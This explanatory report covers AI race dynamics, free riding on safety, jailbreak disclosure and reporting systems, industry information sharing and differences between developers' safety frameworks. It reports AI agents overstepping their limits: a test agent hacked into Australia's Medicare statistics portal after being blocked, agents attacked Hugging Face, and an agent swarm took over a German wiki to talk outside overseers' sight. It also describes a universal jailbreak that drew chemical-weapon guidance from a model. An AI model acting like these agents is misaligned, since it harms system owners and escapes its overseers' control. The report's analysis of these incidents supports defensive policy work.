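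In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective risk of 0.9 lies between them. A leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Two evenly matched firms that both slow down would earn 0.4. The loss of about 1.5% from slowing down alone is enough to keep both firms racing, even though they would be considerably better off if both slowed down.

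Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm's rival sees its models only after they are deployed, the firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before the rival responds. For the same numbers and a constant risk, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts the value of cheating at 0.345 if the rival responds at once and at about 0.417 if the rival takes very long to respond. Cheating becomes better than pacing when the delay exceeds about 0.6 units of time. One unit is how long a firm needs at full speed to gain one unit of capability, so the threshold does not translate into months. Still, the effect of delay shows why Fudenberg and Koh see a use for outside evaluators who can examine models before release.

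Faster progress on safety helps too. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant risk of 0.9 would be enough to rule out perpetual racing. The model takes g as given and does not cover how to raise it. But companies that sped up safety research by sharing it might also make each other more willing to slow down.

### How much each cause of racing matters

A developer may race because it ignores harm to others or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these causes. In the paper, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to put into making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all three, and the first lab to reach AI better than human experts has the best chance of winning a large commercial prize.

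Gan asks how far cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over time, would have to fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay. If the three labs decided together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would make up for receiving income later. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it would demand three times as much, or 0.75 points. The chance to take the prize from its rivals adds another 7.5 points. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times what the labs would accept together.

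These are the model's results when the three causes operate in different combinations:

| Situation | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds | about 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early brings no advantage in the contest | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule sets the pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

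Removing the contest alone lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, and making labs count all the hazard they add lowers it by 42. These reductions add up to more than the 69 points that a common rule achieves, because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger it does count. So it makes little sense to attribute a fixed percentage of the problem to either cause. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%, making labs count the full hazard works slightly better than removing the contest, lowering the risk to about 8% rather than 10%.

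The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. So the model's figures are not forecasts or evidence that the contest is strong. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only partly and the risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve.

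In this model, a shared safety requirement makes racing less dangerous, so labs race harder. If every lab must raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%, but each lab also raises its research share from 50% to 75%. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

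Fudenberg and Koh find that better safety encourages restraint, whereas Gan finds that it encourages speed. Much of the difference probably arises because Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can slow down when a rival does. Gan's labs choose one research share and keep to it, so none can reward another for holding back. Shared safety work may therefore achieve more if companies can also see how fast their rivals are moving. Better safety still lowers the risk in Gan's model, although labs use up part of the gain by racing faster.

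### Does a larger catastrophe make companies more careful?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that companies would keep racing however great the danger became. If a disaster hurts everyone equally, a company that waits suffers just as much as one that deploys. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect the company's choice, which depends only on the advantage of being first. A worse disaster makes the race more harmful to everyone without slowing it.

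The harm from a disaster affects a company's decision to race only if waiting would make the disaster less likely. Let W be the value of being first, S the value of being second and D the harm from the disaster. If waiting lowers the disaster's probability by x, racing is better only when W − S > xD. When x is zero, D drops out, as Tan says. When x is above zero, a large enough D makes waiting better. Tan assumes a race already under way in which the rival will press on and the winner takes nearly everything, so waiting achieves almost nothing. Tan contrasts this with Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study the stage before the race starts and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. The prospect of a large disaster therefore gives companies more reason to wait when they can still influence each other than when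 they believe a rival will cause it anyway.

The number of competitors also affects how much developers spend on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety towards speed and makes disaster more likely if one of them succeeds. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to lose by building AGI. According to the paper, mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor could help in some circumstances.

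In Gan's model, the risk also rises with the number of labs, from 53% for two to 75% for three and 81% for four. Both models leave out most of what people value about competition, such as lower prices and protection against a monopoly. They also concern a race for one enormous prize, and competition can affect everyday products quite differently.

### When competition makes products safer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The agencies bear the cost of accidents, and the provider benefits from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

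Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so each tries to stay ahead. With five agencies selling fairly similar services, and moderate assumptions about how quickly training reduces accidents, the formulas imply nearly twice the level of investment they would choose together. More competition doesn't always bring more safety, because extra competitors also reduce each agency's sales, leaving it less to gain from further investment.

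The provider may invest too little in safety because its work helps every agency, but bargaining over fees gives it only part of the gain. Suppose it receives half, its training data are only moderately useful to the agencies, and the agencies still do some training of their own. Under subscription fees, the provider then sets its safety investment at about a quarter of the level that would be best for the industry. This is the free-riding condition inside a supply chain. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

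Tsoy's model covers frequent, limited errors and excludes catastrophes. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers. Within those limits, it supports part of an argument made by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. When he rejected an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, he said people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*.

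Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg also pointed to legal liability and to Meta's own conduct. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its competitors to do the same. In terms of the free-riding condition, he was claiming that a developer's own share of the benefit is already large enough to justify spending on safety.

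For many failures, developers plausibly have enough incentive of their own to invest in safety. A business that buys an agent to process invoices will quickly notice if it cheats or deletes files, and can switch to another supplier. Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety mainly because regulation, liability and markets already make them bear much of the cost of failures. Anthropic and OpenAI also built their strongest safeguards without any industry-wide agreement requiring it.

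But a model that does what the user asks does not protect other people when the user wants to hurt them. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack would prefer the more obedient model. The victims usually have no contract with the developer and cannot punish it by switching to another product. The incentive Zuckerberg describes is therefore strongest for accidents that affect paying users and weakest for misuse, where safeguards may even drive some customers away.

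Customers' limited information and companies' limited assets also weaken the incentive to spend on safety. Askell and colleagues point out that customers often cannot judge how safe a complex system is, and that waiting for failures to reveal it is a bad method when a failure could be irreversible. A company also cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth 100 and could cause a loss of 1,000, neither liability nor reputation can make it bear the other 900. Meta's delay is at most evidence that some extra safety work was worth its cost to Meta. It doesn't show whether a longer delay would have been worthwhile for everyone else.

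### What would count as evidence

Measuring free riding directly requires knowing what a safeguard costs, how much loss it prevents and how much of that loss would have fallen on the developer. Companies know something about the cost but have little reason to publish it. The prevented loss is harder to estimate, especially for disasters that have never happened. The 2026 models derive what companies would do under stated assumptions, and none of them estimates free riding from what AI companies have actually spent.

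Tan cites safety researchers who left OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024 and said that commercial deadlines had taken precedence over safety. Their departures are some evidence that competition affects decisions. But they do not show how much the companies underspent, and people may also leave a company that spends more on safety than its rivals.

Researchers could learn more by watching how a developer responds when a competitor improves its safeguards. If safety depends on total effort, and further effort brings diminishing returns, a free rider would cut its own spending. In a weakest-link game, where safety depends on the developer making the least effort, an improvement by that developer would lead the others to improve too. But companies might also raise their spending to keep up in the market, as Tsoy's travel agencies do. A change in the law would give a cleaner comparison, particularly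 if it made some developers responsible for a harm and left others' responsibility unchanged.

One could also compare different harms, though little evidence is available. One of the models that the AI Security Institute attacked resisted biological requests far longer than other harmful ones. This does not fit the simplest theory, under which one might expect a developer to spend little on preventing a biological attack because most of the victims would not be its customers.

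The free-riding condition is consistent with that result, because even a small share of an enormous loss may exceed the cost of a filter. Under that condition, neglect should be worst for harms that are moderately serious and spread over many strangers, such as fraud. But the developer's staff may also care about preventing mass death. Askell and colleagues do not believe that companies pursue only profit, and they warn that treating companies as if they did can help make it true.

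Perhaps the most practical test is whether a developer installs defences that are already public, because copying them is much cheaper than inventing them. A developer that doesn't may be free riding, but it may also lack the right engineers, underestimate the danger or worry about refusing too many harmless requests. FAR.AI's public ranking removes another excuse by showing customers which models were easy to break. If the weak developers catch up soon after such a ranking, poor information was probably a large part of the problem. If they improve only when a law or a major customer requires it, their own share of the benefit was probably too small to justify the expense.

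## What is lost when knowledge of attacks and failures stays inside one company?

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so the first company to learn of one could often protect other companies' users by warning those companies. If it says nothing, the others have to find the weakness themselves, perhaps only after somebody has used it. Accidents raise a similar problem, because a company whose agent breaks into someone else's server may know about it long before the server's owner does.

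### Where a jailbreak report stops

In October 2025, the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI. His evidence included redacted screenshots of the model giving step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company's bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, does not cover the model's behaviour, so he wrote to the email address the company gives for such problems and received only an automated reply.

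Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) tell this story in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* as part of a campaign for a better system. They have direct experience, but they are advocates, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. xAI may have read the report and fixed the problem without answering, but Barton-Cooper had no way to find out.

Reporting to another company might not have been easier for him. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a definite procedure for reporting jailbreaks. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for them because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers people to use the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button and a form for unlawful content, neither of which had a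 place to explain how the jailbreak worked. They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google may be right that many jailbreaks need more than a quick patch, but its engineers would still need to know about the attacks to do the longer work.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bounty programmes. Researchers must apply to join and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal jailbreaks without permission, even after the company has fixed them. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Some confidentiality makes sense, since a published jailbreak could help an attacker before the developer repairs the model. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements leave it unclear whether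 a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 shows that a developer can be less restrictive. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also report it to other affected companies and publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic.

The developer then decides how serious the jailbreak is, often by a rubric that outsiders cannot see. A high grade would embarrass a company that advertises strong safeguards, so the company has some reason to grade low. Anthropic and several partners have published a common severity framework for cyber jailbreaks, but a researcher with a chemical weapons jailbreak still has to accept the developer's private judgement.

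Even when a report leads one company to fix a flaw, other companies may not hear about it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The researcher has to warn each company separately, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent that.

### How software companies handle the same problem

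Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a small program for opening image files, and thirty companies have built that program into their products. The researcher can send one report to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports since 1988. Its staff check the report, work out which companies need to know, and warn them under an embargo, a limited period in which the companies prepare repairs and nobody publishes the flaw. CERT/CC then publishes an advisory, and it can also give the flaw a standard identification number so that suppliers and customers can tell whether they are discussing the same problem.

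The embargo ends, so no company can suppress the finding indefinitely. A company that ignores the warning will eventually have to explain to its customers why its product is still vulnerable.

This procedure does not fit jailbreaks perfectly. A software patch usually removes a particular bug, but a model trained to resist one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a close variant. Publication could also permanently expose the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential even after the embargo, and let researchers describe the attack only in general terms. That would reduce the danger, though a skilled attacker might still be able to carry out the attack from the general description.

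FLARE-AI, an open-source tool built by Longpre and colleagues, is meant to make AI flaws easier to report. The existing forms they studied have 7 to 53 fields and classify flaws in incompatible ways. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their form has six required fields. It produces a machine-readable report, suggests recipients and lets the reporter choose among them. One possible recipient is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure to affected companies where they think it warranted.

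When FLARE-AI was released in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It cannot make a developer reply, and nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It would have saved Barton-Cooper some effort if he had wanted to warn several companies, but xAI could still have ignored him.

### What the developers tell each other

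Developers also discover attacks themselves, and some have agreed to share them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all the Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. The Forum had already helped alert researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

The agreement covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to manipulate models or access them without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company could share a collection of jailbreaks, for example, or a finding that a model can help with a cyberattack. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving a filter or designing a test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier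 AI Risks* (2026) lists the six firms in the pilot as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete improvements across member firms. It did not say how many reports members had shared or how long repairs took, and it gave no example of one company blocking an attack because another had warned it. These statements are evidence that members share information, but they cannot show how much the sharing improves safety.

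The article *Frontier Model Forum* relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese competitors copying their models by training new models on the originals' answers. The account is second-hand and contains little about jailbreaks. If it is accurate, it fits the economics of private safeguards rather well, because the companies sharing the warnings also lose money from the copying.

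xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's test, is not among the six. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with non-members, which could therefore matter more than better sharing among firms that already have strong defences. But Google was in the pilot, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro also broke easily in that test, to attacks built from publicly available techniques. A lack of warnings can hardly explain that result. Companies also have to act on what they know.

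### Eighty-eight days in Australia

The Forum's agreement does not cover people outside the industry whose systems a developer's agent has damaged or entered, and they need a different kind of warning. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model by having an agent research medical spending. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, blocked its access to some information, the agent hacked in. It viewed non-public statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

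Documents released to the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out, give this sequence:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent entered the portal | – |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 |
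| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 5 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office heard about it | 4 |

OpenAI discovered the breach during a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

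If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had needed the same five days to respond, the portal would have gone offline on 17 August instead of 15 September. That could not have prevented the break-in, but other intruders could have used the same flaw during those 29 days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The government lost time too, because nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following day, about 36 hours after it arrived, and the news then took eight more days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

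Another incident might have served as a warning of the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) describes the incident as closely parallel to the later attack and reports that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees.

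How much a warning could have achieved depends on when OpenAI found out. If it knew before July, other developers could have checked whether their own supposedly isolated agents were communicating through outside websites, and Hugging Face could have watched for similar activity. If OpenAI found out only during its later review, a warning would have come too late for Hugging Face, but not for the owners of other websites. Counting back the employees' "weeks" from early September does not establish when OpenAI found out.

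### Deciding in advance who calls whom

OpenAI and the Australian government were both improvising. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that this is a general weakness. Developers' safety policies cover in some detail how to prevent disasters and what a company will do when its own model crosses a threshold. They give much less detail on how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed, so the people responsible may have their first serious conversation during a crisis.

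Mengesha attributes the neglect of preparation partly to free riding, because preparation is a public good. Plans also limit managers' choices, and a company may prefer to keep its rivals and regulators uncertain about what it would do.

The proposed remedy is for each organisation to write down its "if-then" plans and share them with the others in advance. A public authority would maintain a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to make itself more powerful. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file a plan stating what event would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and everyone would practise carrying them out. Mengesha suggests making organisations post a bond, which they would lose if the event occurred and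 they failed to act.

For the Medicare breach, OpenAI's plan might have been to tell a system's owner within 24 hours if its agent entered without permission. The agency's plan might have listed the officials who needed to know. Comparing the plans would have raised the question of where OpenAI should send its warning, and somebody might have suggested a phone number instead of a mailbox that staff checked once a day.

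The proposal remains untested in AI, and Mengesha acknowledges several ways it could fail. A company might file an impressive plan that it could not carry out, and others might then prepare less because they trusted it. Mengesha still thinks an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later. That is plausible for simple matters such as contact details and notice deadlines, where a bad plan is easy to spot, but less clear for a scenario like the escaped model, which nobody has experience handling.

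Some experts support this kind of preparation. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank work on AI security. They ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness. Sharing information and incident reports ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness but second for importance. These rankings are opinions, not measured benefits, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell related services.

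### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

A report about an unrepaired weakness could help attackers, and each additional recipient could leak it. If twelve organisations received the report and each independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central collection of flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store the reports itself.

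How much this matters depends on how hard the attack is to find. Secrecy would probably protect very little when jailbreaks are as easy to find as FAR.AI's were for Grok 4.5. The case for secrecy, or at least for telling only a few recipients, is stronger for a rare attack on a well-defended model's biological safeguards. But researchers who have nowhere to report a jailbreak may post it on social media or sell it.

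Companies also worry about trade secrets. The wording of a jailbreak usually reveals little about how a filter works, and if an outsider discovered the jailbreak, the company can hardly claim the discovery as its own. The worry is more reasonable for incidents during training or testing, which can reveal an unreleased model's capabilities. The Forum tries to address this by limiting how members may use what they receive, and says that its procedures protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

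Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. If a company records a weakness and does not fix it, a victim could later use the record to show that the company was warned and was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this may be why some reports go unanswered, although they have no direct evidence of it. Such records are valuable to victims, but companies may avoid learning about their own failures if keeping records is too risky. The Forum recommends designing voluntary sharing so that it does not accidentally trigger duties to report to regulators. That would encourage companies to be candid with each other, but it could also leave the government unaware of dangers they know about.

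### When sharing replaces a company's own work

Sharing can leave the public no safer, even without leaks or lawsuits, because a company that receives other people's discoveries may search less itself. Suppose two developers pay to look for attacks on their models. Each unit of money finds one attack, and knowing about K attacks saves a developer 8√K in losses. A developer working alone does best to spend 16, because each further unit would save less than one unit of losses. If the two share everything and never find the same attack, each still wants to know about 16 attacks but needs to pay for only 8, so neither ends up knowing about more attacks than before.

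| Arrangement | Each developer spends | Attacks each knows about | Each developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Sharing, with each choosing its own budget | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Sharing, with budgets that maximise their joint gain | 32 | 64 | 32 |

Sharing without agreed budgets saves the developers money, but neither learns about any more attacks. Agreed budgets would quadruple the number of attacks each knows about. But they would be hard to maintain, because a developer that secretly stopped searching could rely on the other's 32 discoveries and gain about 45.

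The result is better when the developers are unequal. Suppose the second developer bears less of the harm and saves only 2√K. Alone, it would spend 1 and know about one attack. If the first developer shares its 16 discoveries, the second will spend nothing on searching and know about all 16. The second developer is free riding, and total spending falls from 17 to 16, but its model becomes much harder to attack if it installs the defences. The public may be much better off when misuse depends on the weakest model.

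Shared information can also make a company's own work more productive. For example, engineers training a filter can achieve more with the same effort if they have a better collection of jailbreaks. If a developer that spends x on its own work saved 8√x without sharing and 12√x with it, sharing would raise the budget that maximizes its net savings from 16 to 36.

Economists have modelled how sharing information affects firms' own investment in ordinary computer security. In the model of Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn (2003), shared information replaces some of each firm's spending, whereas Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose (2005) found that sharing and investment can reinforce each other. For AI, a ready-to-install defence seems more likely to replace a company's own work, while raw examples of attacks seem more likely to add to it. The Frontier Model Forum could test this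 by publishing how quickly its members block attacks they learn about from each other, and whether they spend more or less on their own testing than before they joined.

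## Can developers' safety claims be compared without a shared test?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind also has a "Critical" level for cyber, but a less capable model could probably reach it. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber level. Someone who compared the three companies' public statements could easily misjudge whose model was most dangerous and whose safeguards were strongest.

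### Three frameworks for one danger

Anthropic's position is the easiest to misread because the company assesses cyber misuse under a different document from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version of that policy in effect since July lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might commit sabotage, and one for the automation of research. The company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence and sorts capabilities into tiers. Anthropic wrote it to comply with a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic also named the large-scale discovery of software flaws as one of four catastrophic risks when it proposed new regulation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

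OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at the Critical level for cyber can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's practice has changed in the meantime. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches customers.

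In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release and tests later versions if they have changed enough. Because a model may improve between tests, Google also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

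| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | Tiers in the compliance framework, none in the main policy | High and Critical, with Critical requiring attacks that need little human guidance | Enough help with attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Timing of assessment | A risk report every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for some more capable models | Before each new stage of use | Before the first external release and after important changes |
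| Enough protection | A "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Remaining risk at an "acceptable level" |
| Who judges | The chief executive and a responsible officer, sometimes with the board | The company, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | An internal governance body |

The Anthropic entries on timing, protection and judges come from its main policy, so they do not necessarily describe how it handles cyber misuse.

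### Which differences matter?

Some of these differences are only wording. When a model reaches a critical level, Google requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's "strong argument" is nearly the same thing, and OpenAI now uses safety cases too. The frameworks also share most of their structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve developers and lists elements that include capability thresholds, protection against theft of the model, safeguards on its use, and conditions for halting a release.

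OpenAI and Google both use the word "critical", but Google's critical level is probably closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical, since Google's critical level and OpenAI's High both require the company to have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A translation table would not solve this problem, because OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do, while Google's describes how much harm the model would add.

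Suppose a model lets a moderately skilled criminal break into hospitals ten times faster but needs the criminal's help at every step. It might well reach Google's threshold but would not reach OpenAI's Critical level. A model that attacks without help but finds only flaws that defenders can quickly repair could reach Critical but not Google's threshold. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar objection to OpenAI's High level, which requires "automating" cyber operations, because AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything.

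The frameworks also differ on when protection begins. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, although it has separate rules for protecting models from theft and for models that might undermine human control. OpenAI's Critical level also applies during development. So two companies could each truthfully report that their model had met their requirements, even if only one had protected its model during testing.

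None of the frameworks gives a number for how much risk is acceptable, and METR noted in 2025 that there was no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as "sufficiently minimize", but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) said that earlier versions of Google's framework left out the details of the analysis behind its thresholds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the current version, calls it an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

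A developer's internal judgement can still be sound. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) describes the preliminary internal tests that led OpenAI to say at first that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and classified the model as Critical, which was hardly in its commercial interest. But an outsider cannot tell from this whether Google or Anthropic would have classified Astra the same way, or whether either company has a model that OpenAI would call Critical.

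### Standards that depend on competitors

Developers themselves need to compare safeguards because their own rules partly depend on what competitors do. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protection. Google reasons that its own release would then probably add little risk. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

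This reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose three companies offer equally capable, poorly protected models, and a criminal has a 30% chance of getting help with a serious attack. If one company added strong safeguards, the chance would fall only to 28%, because the criminal could use the other two models. If all three did, it would fall to 3%. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds 2 percentage points of risk, although together they add 27.

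Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because of this collective action problem. The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. If Anthropic relies on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with those competitors and get explicit approval from its board and the trust that oversees the company. Google warns that some of its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant companies adopted similar ones.

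Anthropic also makes promises that depend on its competitors' safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model (one roughly able to automate AI research) can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own models until it matches them. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could install at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. A shared test could supply part of that information and make the promises easier to enforce.

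OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in 2026 without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In December, the company proposed common standards requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed set levels of capability. It suggested basing those levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests.

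Even when developers report the same metric, their results may not be comparable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because the company calculated them with internal code.

### How two honest tests can disagree

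Suppose a university and a security consultancy test one model on the same ten break-in tasks. They agree that the model is dangerous if it completes at least half. The model succeeds in 50% of its attempts on four of the tasks and in 10% of its attempts on the other six.

The university gives the model one attempt at each task. It can expect 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.1 = 2.6 successes, so it will probably report that the model is below the threshold. The consultancy allows ten attempts and counts a task as completed if any attempt succeeds. It can expect 4 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) + 6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 7.9 successes, so it will probably report that the model is dangerous.

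Neither the consultancy nor the university has made a mistake. The consultancy's result is more relevant if a criminal can practise on a copy of the target's software, because nobody would notice nine failed attempts. The university's result is more relevant if the first failure would set off an alarm. If each published only its conclusion, a reader might suspect one of them of dishonesty or think they had tested different models.

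Testers who want comparable results have to agree on more than the number of attempts:

| What to fix | What can go wrong otherwise | A possible rule for cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | One test covers complete attacks and another covers advice about them | Breaking into a well-defended company network |
| The task set | A developer looks safer because its tests were harder to complete | The same 100 simulated networks for every model |
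| Effort to draw out capability | A capable model looks harmless because nobody used it well | Ten attempts, standard hacking tools and two weeks of preparation |
| The attacker's budget | Safeguards that stop a hobbyist fail against a criminal group | $5,000 to get past the safeguards |
| The scoring rule | One tester gives credit for partial success and another does not | Only a complete break-in counts |
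| The pass mark | Each company decides what is acceptable | At most 2 of the 100 networks |
| The tester | The developer chooses which results to publish | An independent laboratory that publishes every result |

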